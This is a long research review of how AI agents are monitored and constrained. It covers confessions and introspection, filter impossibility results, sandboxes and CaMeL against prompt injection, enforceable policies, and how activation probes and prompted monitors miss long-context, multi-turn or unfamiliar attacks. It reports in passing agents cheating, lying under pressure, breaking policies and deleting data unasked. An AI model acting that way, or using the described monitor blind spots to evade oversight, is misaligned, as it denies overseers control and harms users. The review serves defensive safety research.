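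Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports tests in which Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. It did so on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Some of those admissions may be true, since ordinary models do invent citations. But if a confession could block an action, false admissions at a rate near Llama's would stop a lot of harmless work.

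*Split Personality Training* proposes a way to keep the self-report from interfering with the model's main job. Its developers train a small set of additional weights to produce honest reports, and switch them off during the model's ordinary work. The training therefore can't change how the model acts, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights the model uses for its tasks. A harness could in principle switch the extra weights on after each tool call, with the whole conversation still in context. This would be partway between self-monitoring and monitoring by a second model.

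### What a model knows about itself

The premise that a model knows its own reasons depends on what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you know about directly but other people have to infer from your behaviour. A language model with this kind of access could detect a bad reason for an action even if its visible behaviour didn't reveal it.

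Any advantage a model gets from privileged access to its own internal states would come from its weights and context. A fresh copy with the same weights and the same text would compute the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences, so if the acting model can introspect, the copy can too. Privileged access would therefore favour self-monitoring over monitoring by a different model or by one with less information, but not over monitoring by an identical model that received the entire conversation.

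Researchers have tested for privileged access in several ways, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results mixed. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information missing from the records.

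Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities that models assigned to the sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In later work, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song's team asked models to estimate their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Models were no better at estimating their own temperature than that of other models.

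In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern of activations associated with a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. In some settings, models detected the addition and correctly named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Some models could also use a record of their earlier intentions to distinguish their own output from text that Lindsey had inserted as if they had written it.

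That last ability could help a monitor, because a model might recognise a tool call it hadn't intended to make. It would help less with an overeager agent, which does intend the action. It might not help with a prompt injection, since a successful injection changes what the agent is trying to do.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether tests like these show introspection. In one type of test, a model predicts labels derived from its own activations. They found that simple classifiers did equally well using only the input text. In another, a model has to detect tampering with its activations, but models couldn't reliably distinguish this from manipulation of the input. They may have been noticing only that something was unusual.

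*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured how 12 model configurations from six companies behaved in nine evaluations of problems such as cheating, lying under pressure and breaking policies during agent tasks. They then asked each model to predict how often it would behave in a given way under different conditions. A correlation of 1 between predictions and behaviour would be perfect, and 0 would mean the predictions were useless for ranking the conditions.

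| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models seem to have had a rough theory of how AI systems behave and no detectable special knowledge of themselves. Frontier models described themselves no more accurately than smaller ones did, which is evidence against the hope that self-knowledge improves automatically as models do. Models also described themselves too favourably. Their estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

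These averages could be misleading if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing specific to itself to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the model-specific share of behaviour as 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between one model's behaviour and the average of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If *r*/*c* is 0.95, the share is about 0.10, which is roughly what they found for cheating. In the two evaluations of agents following company policies, the share was as high as 0.97, but self-prediction reached only 0.11 and 0.22. However, the models received only the opening of each agent task, and it is hard for anyone to forecast a long interaction from its opening.

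A model can still make useful judgements about its actions without introspection. To decide whether the user authorised a deletion, it has to read the request and the command, which are both available as text. In BlackSwan, the model looks for facts about the user's accounts and doesn't examine its own motives. Weak self-knowledge mainly undermines the claim that the acting model has an advantage over other capable readers of the same text. Any advantage shrinks further if models are lenient towards their own actions.

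### The theorem about weaker filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically against relying on external monitors that use little compute. Their main theorem concerns filters that read a prompt before the model does. They prove that, for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there can be a source of harmful prompts, and a model that acts on them, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

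The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Some problems take a minimum number of steps to solve, one after another, however many processors work on them. Cryptographers rely on this assumption but haven't proved it.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, notes from a lecture by Gluch, put this precisely. If the model uses *t* steps per token, the theorem covers filters that use far fewer than *t*^ε steps, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If *t* were a trillion and ε were 0.5, that would mean far fewer than a million steps.
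- The filter's developer can send prompts to the model and study its answers, but the filter can't inspect the model's weights or internal computation while in use.
- The filter has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

Ball and colleagues consider the gap in computing time between the filter and the model realistic. If a trustworthy filter were as capable as the model, a developer could use the filter in place of the model. If the filter weren't known to be trustworthy, the developer would have to align it too. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) similarly observes that in practice a filter is often a small classifier, while the model can reason at length as it writes.

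One reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case. Ball and colleagues construct a special model for the proof, and Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the result doesn't show that any particular deployed model is vulnerable. It also doesn't establish how often a filter would fail on ordinary attacks, which the error rates of Anthropic's classifiers measure. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but argue that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial later led to damaging real attacks.

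Another reply is that a monitor can judge the action as well as the prompt. Even if a filter can't recognise a harmful request, the agent still has to issue a tool call to delete the files, and a monitor can inspect that call. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about outputs that covers even filters with more computing time than the model, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Deleting a shared branch that the user said to keep is easy to recognise as harmful. One of their hard cases is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They add that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to judge how harmful it is, which would limit every kind of veto, including the model's own.

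Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement can't be separated from intelligence, but this doesn't establish that a model should check its own actions. Their theorem is equally compatible with using probes, which read the model's internal computation and so fall outside its assumptions. It also leaves open whether an external monitor as powerful as the acting model could succeed. The model in the proof carries out the harmful request once it understands it, so asking it to check its own actions would offer no protection.

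## The view that fixed limits should do most of the work

The monitors described so far all make judgements that are sometimes wrong. Some security engineers think this rules them out as the main defence. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker only has to find the other 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison applies the same standard to commercial filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks. When Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, he wrote that he still wanted a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically, so that a given action is either always allowed or always blocked.

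This argument is about attackers, who can keep trying until something works. An overeager agent isn't looking for gaps in the monitor, so a monitor that catches 99% of accidental deletions prevents almost all of the damage. Fixed limits still help with accidents because they cap the damage from mistakes that nobody thought to include in the monitor's instructions.

### Sandboxes and allowlists

A fixed limit restricts what an agent can reach, whatever its reasons for acting. A sandbox does this by isolating the agent's code, while an allowlist names the permitted tools, files or addresses and denies everything else. A list of forbidden actions is weaker, because its author has to foresee every dangerous case. In the branch example, a developer could give the agent a credential that lets it read the shared server and add branches but not delete them. The deletion would then fail no matter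 how the agent had understood the request.

Progent, a research system, checks the name and arguments of each tool call against written rules. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

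Fixed rules can still be wrong. Yang's AgentTrust has 170 rules, and its verdicts were correct in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios, which is also a failure by Willison's standard. Many of its rules are meant to recognise a dangerous command from its text, which is still classification even without a model. A sandbox is more dependable because it controls the file or connection itself, without interpreting the command.

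Chrome applies the same idea to websites. Parker describes "origin sets", where an origin is roughly one website. For each task, Chrome is designed to keep one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe might be able to read the recipe site but act only on the grocer's. If a page contains a frame from a site on neither list, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model. With these limits, even an agent completely misled by an injection can send data only to sites on the second list. The first version kept only that second list.

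### Separating instructions from data in CaMeL

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never sees emails, web pages or other outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on this design and adds rules about where data may go. If a user asks for a meeting reminder to go to Bob, whose address is in the latest email, CaMeL works like this:

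1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the Python language, that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model picks out Bob's address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from the email.
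5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a fixed rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the user's settings already list the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL asks the user.

An injection in the email can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the whole program before the interpreter fetched the email. The injection could still corrupt the address, so CaMeL needs the labels and the final rule as well as the two models.

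CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The drop was larger when Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it with five models on 112 professional tasks in which a main agent delegates work to others. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They switched off CaMeL's rules about data, so the whole loss came from separating planning from reading. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, and does poorly when the next step depends on what a document says.

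On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%, so a developer using either would lose a good deal of usefulness for a small measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a model could succeed more often than the benchmark's fixed attacks, and a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model is most valuable in that case. They also show that the guarantee for a single agent doesn't automatically extend to a team. The attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all did so where one agent passed work to another, and none succeeded once the researchers kept instructions and data apart there too.

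The design fits less well when an agent operates a computer through its screen. A call to send an email has a clear meaning that a rule can refer to, but a click at certain coordinates could log in, delete data or do nothing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a standard benchmark.

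### Rules that a watching mechanism can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls work this way, and so does a veto that ends an agent's run. Such a mechanism can't see the future or compare this run with others that might have happened, and it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows at a definite step and can't be repaired by anything that follows. In symbols, for every run σ that breaks the rule, there is some *i* such that

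σ[..*i*]τ breaks the rule for every continuation τ,

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ.

The rule "no network message after reading a secret file" is a safety property, meaning that no later step can make a violation acceptable. To enforce it, a monitor only needs to record whether the agent has read the file. Suppose the agent sends a status report, reads the file, edits some code and then tries to send a second report. The monitor allows the first three steps and blocks the fourth. AgentTrust includes a similar tracker, which looks for calls that are harmless separately but dangerous in a particular order.

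"The task is eventually finished" is not a safety property, because an agent might still finish however many steps it has wasted, so no step definitely breaks the rule. A monitor could enforce a limit of 50 tool calls by stopping an agent that reaches it, but that wouldn't finish the task. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver.

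Whether an agent's message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have done if the secret had been different. Suppose a secret file says whether a company is about to be sold, and an agent that has read it posts "No meeting on Friday". The message reveals nothing if the agent would have posted it whatever the file said. But if the agent would have kept the meeting had there been no sale, anyone who knows that can work out the secret. A monitor watching a single run can't tell these cases apart, because the run looks the same in both. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages after the agent reads the file, but that also blocks harmless messages.

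A language model reviewer can estimate what the agent would otherwise have done, or whether it is likely to finish, but these estimates aren't guarantees.

Schneider's limit doesn't apply to a mechanism that can analyse a program before it runs, and CaMeL's plans are programs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use this to check rules that CaMeL can't express, because CaMeL evaluates its rules one tool call at a time. In one of their examples, a security team requires its agent to close every incident ticket it opens:

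Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket))).

CaMeLoT follows every path through the plan. If a path leaves a ticket open, CaMeLoT reports that path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan before any tool runs. The analysis simplifies loops, so it rejects some safe plans. It also requires a complete plan in advance, whereas agents such as Claude Code choose each step after reading the result of the previous one.

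### Mechanisms that can change actions

A mechanism can enforce more rules if it can alter actions as well as stop them. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analysed "edit automata", which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. For example, an edit automaton can enforce the rule that any program that acts must eventually write an audit record. This rule isn't a safety property, because a missing record could always be written later. The automaton holds back the program's actions, lets the program continue as if they had happened, and releases them only once the program writes the record.

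This works for an agent's file edits, which the harness can keep in a temporary copy, but not when the agent needs a response from the outside world. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't tell the agent an email was sent, then wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, use a related device called a shield. It uses a model of the environment to check whether each action the system chooses could lead to a violation of a formal rule, and if so, substitutes a safe action. The shield is only as reliable as that model, and nobody has a precise model of everything a programming agent might affect.

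### Complete mediation

All these results assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. A rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the monitor, because editing its rules or memory could change what it allows.

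Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, studied how far real products meet this requirement. They identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a command in a separate process, or a background process that outlives the call that started it. For each place where developers put controls, they worked out which paths a control there could check:

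| Position of the control | Paths checked, out of 15 | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway to remote tool servers | 1 | Full content of the tool request |
| Gateway that all tool servers must use | 3 | Full content of the tool request |
| The agent's own harness | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

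These counts leave out paths where coverage depends on the installation. Even in combination, controls outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, miss five paths entirely. The kernel has the widest coverage, but a control there can detect only that a process opened a file, not which tool call or request led to it. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are in the positions with narrower coverage.

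Toyoda and colleagues then replayed 15 fixed actions through real agent software and compared each control's log with an independent record from the kernel. Controls in the harness and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a product that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. Adding ActPlane to the other controls would presumably have covered 14 of the 15 actions, which is a good argument for using controls at more than one level. The tests exercised only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the rest come from analysing the designs. "Checked" means only that a control evaluated the action, and the tests didn't measure whether it made the right decision.

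### Distinctions that fixed rules miss

"Never delete a shared branch unless the user asked for it" is a safety property, because any violation happens at the moment of deletion. Schneider's theorem therefore doesn't rule out enforcing it with a monitor. But the monitor has to determine whether the user asked, and the only evidence is a sentence such as "clean up old branches". A fixed rule can't establish what that sentence authorised. Critics of relying mainly on fixed limits conclude that tight limits will stop much of the work people want agents to do.

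Singh and Srinivasa found this problem when they tested a programming agent on small, specially written tasks. A sandbox with no network access prevented all the harm they were measuring, but the agent completed only six of eight harmless runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. Every failure was an upload that the user had requested, so the failure rate depends on how many uploads the researchers included.

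They then let software outside the sandbox send requests to an approved service. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that sent a secret to the same service, because the rule restricted the destination and not the content. In a small follow-up, a rule that permitted only one exact text stopped both attack runs, but it also stopped two harmless runs with slightly different formatting. Allowing for formatting differences fixed this. A fixed rule can therefore be safe and usable if its author knows exactly what the agent should send, which is realistic for a routine status report but not for most open-ended work.

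Rules about untrusted data can reduce usefulness even more. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two such rules on AgentDojo. One forbids any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the agent's context, and it reduced the share of tasks completed from 83.7% to 33.2%. The other tracks where each piece of data came from, and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both, so tracking the data let the agent complete many more tasks with little apparent loss of security. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a rerun of CaMeL, whose data rules blocked every attack but made usefulness collapse. It also reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without such a loss, so the trade-off may depend a good deal on the design.

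Somebody also has to write and update the rules. Willison admires CaMeL but is "deeply nervous" about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies, which he finds hard himself. If the rules send too many cases to the user, careless approval becomes a problem again.

### Combining limits with judgement

Deployed systems generally use fixed limits for the cases those limits can settle and a model or a person for the rest. AgentTrust applies its rules first and can pass unclear cases to a language model. Codex divides the work this way between its sandbox and Auto-review, and Claude Code does so between users' fixed rules and its reviewer. Auto mode's default policy lists deleting remote branches among the actions to block, but a model interprets that list, so it doesn't give the same guarantee as a credential without permission to delete them.

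Chrome uses several fixed checks alongside its User Alignment Critic. The browser asks the user before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services. It also restricts model-written web addresses to known public ones, and the model has no direct access to saved passwords.

However, the limits on which sites the agent may use depend partly on a model, because a variant of the critic decides whether each new site is relevant to the task. If it wrongly approves a site, the agent gains access only to that additional site.

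## Whether monitors work in situations unlike their training data

An agent's developer can't foresee every request, file and tool the agent will meet, so the monitor will have to judge some actions unlike any it was built or tested on. Researchers call this problem distribution shift. People who favour a large prompted model as the monitor think its main advantage is that it handles unfamiliar actions better. A probe or small classifier learns from examples, so it may rely on surface features that happened to accompany harm in those examples. A large model has much broader knowledge and works from a written description of the harm. But checking everything with a model as capable as the acting model could double the cost of running the system. People who favour small monitors think that better designs and more varied training data can provide most of the same breadth at almost no cost.

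How well a monitor works in situations unlike its training data depends partly on what has changed. Inputs may be longer than any in training, or a harmful request may emerge only over several turns. The subject may be new, the agent may have new tools, or the developer may have replaced the acting model. A new acting model is mainly a problem for probes. New tools can be harder for text classifiers, because some cannot represent a tool's description.

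### From short prompts to million-token inputs

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, tested how well probes trained on short prompts work on very long ones. The probes were meant to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard for a small monitor to detect because they resemble defensive security work and ordinary programming. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all single short prompts.

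For the long inputs, the researchers surrounded a short request with code from public repositories until the whole prompt came close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They put harmful requests at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository, and removed any whose short version appeared in the training data. They set the probes' thresholds on short prompts. The results, in per cent, were:

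| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 3.28 |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 4.92 |
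| Maximum probe with 20 scores | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 | 20.85 | 9.84 |
| Selected probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 13.51 | 19.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.37 | 55.41 | 0.2 | 27.41 | 14.75 |

The first probe in the table averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage barely affects the score of a long prompt. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 6, each token of harmless text scores −2, and the probe flags any average above 0. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 2, so the probe flags it. In a million-token prompt containing the same request, the average is −1.9996, so the probe doesn't flag it.

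An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens should count for more, but a long prompt can still dilute a harmful request. If each harmful token had 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the request would have 99% of the total weight in the 100-token prompt and less than 1% in the million-token prompt. The attention probe did almost as well on short attacks as the design the researchers finally selected, so testing only on short prompts would not have revealed this weakness.

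Taking the highest score avoids the dilution. In the example, the maximum is 6 however much code surrounds the request. But with a maximum, any single harmless token can raise a false alarm. If each token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the false-positive rate is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 63% for a million-token one. The design that added up the maxima of 20 separate scores missed no long attacks, but for this reason it flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, compared with about 1% of ordinary short ones.

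The selected probe calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest one. A harmful passage can fill a whole window, so the surrounding code doesn't dilute its score, and the averaging makes a single odd token less likely to trigger an alarm.

The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06%. The percentages fit a test set of 231 attacks, which would mean 7 misses for the probe and 14 for Flash, a gap small enough that it could be chance. Still, the probe matched a much larger monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The results for the prompted models also show that general-purpose models do not necessarily catch long attacks reliably. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three tested, missed more than half of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is larger than Flash, missed 13.42%.

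The second linear probe uses the highest value of a moving average, a method the researchers took from Anthropic. It caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations. Anthropic's production probe may not have the same problem, because it was trained differently and reads every layer of its model, while Google's probes read only one. The researchers had also tuned their training setup for larger probes than this one.

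### Paying for broader coverage

Training on long inputs also solved the problem of length. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34% of long attacks. But training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe. A developer would have to pay that cost again for each new acting model, and many times when comparing designs.

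The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The design it produced after about 2,500 attempts also relied on maxima. This design missed 4.76% of long attacks without being trained on any, but long inputs weren't entirely new to it because the search had used some to score its attempts.

The cheapest way to use the large model's broader knowledge was a cascade, in which the probe cleared inputs with low scores, flagged those with high scores and sent the rest to a prompted Gemini model. When that model was Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and it sent fewer than a tenth of inputs to Flash. The error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the size of the improvement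 is unclear.

This kind of cascade helps only when the probe gives an unfamiliar input a score between the two thresholds. If a long input pushes a harmful request's score below the lower threshold, as can happen with averaging, the large model never receives the request. Google's design also acts on the probe's highest scores without a second check, so it wouldn't correct false alarms among them. Anthropic's cascade instead sends every flagged exchange to a text classifier.

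### Conversations with several turns

The design that worked for long inputs worked less well on conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of these attacks, about twice as many as Flash. Flash flagged more of the harmless conversations about security, but the sample was small. It apparently flagged 12 of 61, and the probe flagged seven. The probe might have done better with more than the 41 multi-turn attacks in its training data.

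Prompted monitors can also fail on long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent transcripts of between 2 and 64 turns. Even with the extra information they needed for the task, two monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session scores did not predict this drop, so a developer who relies on a prompted model has to test it on sessions as long as those it will monitor.

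### Testing on datasets held out entirely

A monitor can seem to generalize better than it does when its test examples come from the same sources as its training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect with 18 public datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and harmless text. The usual test, five-fold cross-validation, splits all the examples at random into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. In this test, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912.

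At an AUROC of 0.996, a harmless prompt scores above a harmful one in 0.4% of pairs. At 0.912, this happens in 8.8% of pairs, which is 22 times as often. On the three other models Fomin tested in full, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

One likely reason is that many of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. In one dataset, for example, the prompts are emails from the energy company Enron and are all harmless, so a probe can classify them correctly by recognising the style of an office email. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time.

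But such shortcuts may not be the main cause. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts. When Fomin removed 14 features that appeared to be shortcuts, the AUROC hardly changed. Seven standard methods for making classifiers more general did not close the gap. Removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset made the results slightly worse, which suggests that some of that information also helps to identify harm.

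Detection rates also differed greatly between datasets, which the average does not show. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections in tool results that it had not been trained on. The same method detected none of them with a small Qwen model. On HarmBench, a set of directly harmful requests, the Llama probe detected only 43%. A developer could not have predicted any of these figures from the cross-validation score.

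In Fomin's comparison, neither the probe nor the text monitors performed clearly better. At similar false-positive rates, the text classifier Llama Guard caught 97% of directly harmful requests and the probe caught 65%. For prompt injections hidden in documents and other outside material, Llama Guard caught 27% and the probe 53%. Llama Guard could not be tested on InjecAgent because its input format has no place for tool descriptions, and retraining it on new examples would not fix that.

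Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B as a prompted judge of hidden prompt injections and found that its performance depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. Across four sets of instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of the injections, with false-positive rates between 1.4% and 18.9%. With the best practical wording, it caught 46%, while the probe caught 68% at the same false-positive rate. Anthropic and OpenAI use much larger models as reviewers, so this result is only weak evidence against those reviewers.

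### Asking the model to classify before reading its activations

A probe can use the acting model's general knowledge more directly. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. The server then discarded the instruction, so it did not affect the model's answer.

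They tested this on 13 benchmarks, again holding out one dataset at a time. The instruction improved the probe's ranking in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. AUROC rose by an average of 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen 3.5 9B, where the probe was already close to perfect.

The classes didn't need meaningful names to produce a gain. Asking Llama to sort inputs into "A" and "B", without explaining either, gave a gain of 3.6 points, while adding an irrelevant fact gave none. Classifying the inputs seems to make the relevant difference easier for a probe to find. Naming the real classes did help at a strict 1% false-positive rate, and performance at that rate matters more for a deployed monitor than the average ranking.

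This is a useful improvement for very little computation, but it recovers only part of the performance that Fomin's probes lost on unfamiliar datasets. Both studies also tested monitors on prompts, but a monitor of agents has to judge actions. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* found that probes can recognise unfamiliar types of tool-call error, a result that is closer to that task and more encouraging.

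### Replacing the acting model

Developers often change a model after training a probe on it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes on updated versions of the models they were trained on. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information degraded most and those related to refusal least.

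The updated model's activations usually still contained the information, since new probes trained on them recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. However, a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70, which is a low standard for a component that blocks actions.

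A monitor can stop working as intended even if its AUROC stays the same. In the earlier example of seven actions, the harmless ones scored 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold was 0.65. If an update adds 0.1 to every score, the ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. But the highest-scoring harmless action now scores 0.7, so the monitor blocks it, and the false-positive rate rises from zero to one in four.

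Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this in practice. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then tested 16 updates to public models, two of them on a second dataset, giving 18 cases. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 cases, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst, and fell by at least half in one other. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in these 11 cases, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the 18.

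A developer can correct a monitor's false-alarm rate by keeping a set of harmless prompts, scoring them again after each update and choosing a new threshold. This brought the rate back to its target in the nine cases where Shire and Kim report doing it. Mapping new activations to old ones often failed to restore the rate, although it preserved the ranking. A developer also needs labelled harmful examples, because resetting the false-alarm rate doesn't show how many harmful cases the monitor now misses.

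Another option is to make the probe less dependent on one model's internal details. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use the similarity between an input's activations and those of fixed reference examples. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the version with one shared set of references lost an average of 0.1 to 1.2 points after fine-tuning that changed how the model refused requests.

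### Agents in live tasks

A monitor that does well on an agent's recorded actions may do little when it runs alongside a working agent. *OSGuard*, from June 2026, tested monitors in both settings. Its test on recorded actions has 324 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the monitor must label each one as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best monitor, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time.

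The researchers then took 40 ordinary computer tasks that their agent could already complete and made 45 versions with a hidden hazard. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the researchers have added other browsing history that should be kept. The instruction is the same as in the original task, and the agent can still finish safely, but deleting all the browsing history is easier. Without a monitor, the agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely.

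Adding the Gemini monitor reduced unsafe completions from 17 to 15. It turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it, so the number of safe completions remained 28.

The offline score was misleading because most of the recorded actions were easier to judge than those from tasks with hidden hazards. The monitor was right about every action from ordinary tasks, and many of the unsafe or unrelated actions came from a model that had invented a different task for the agent. On actions from the hidden-hazard tasks, its accuracy was only 50%. These actions look like progress towards the user's goal, so the monitor has to detect what in the surroundings makes them harmful. It received the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, but not the earlier steps, which may have made this harder.

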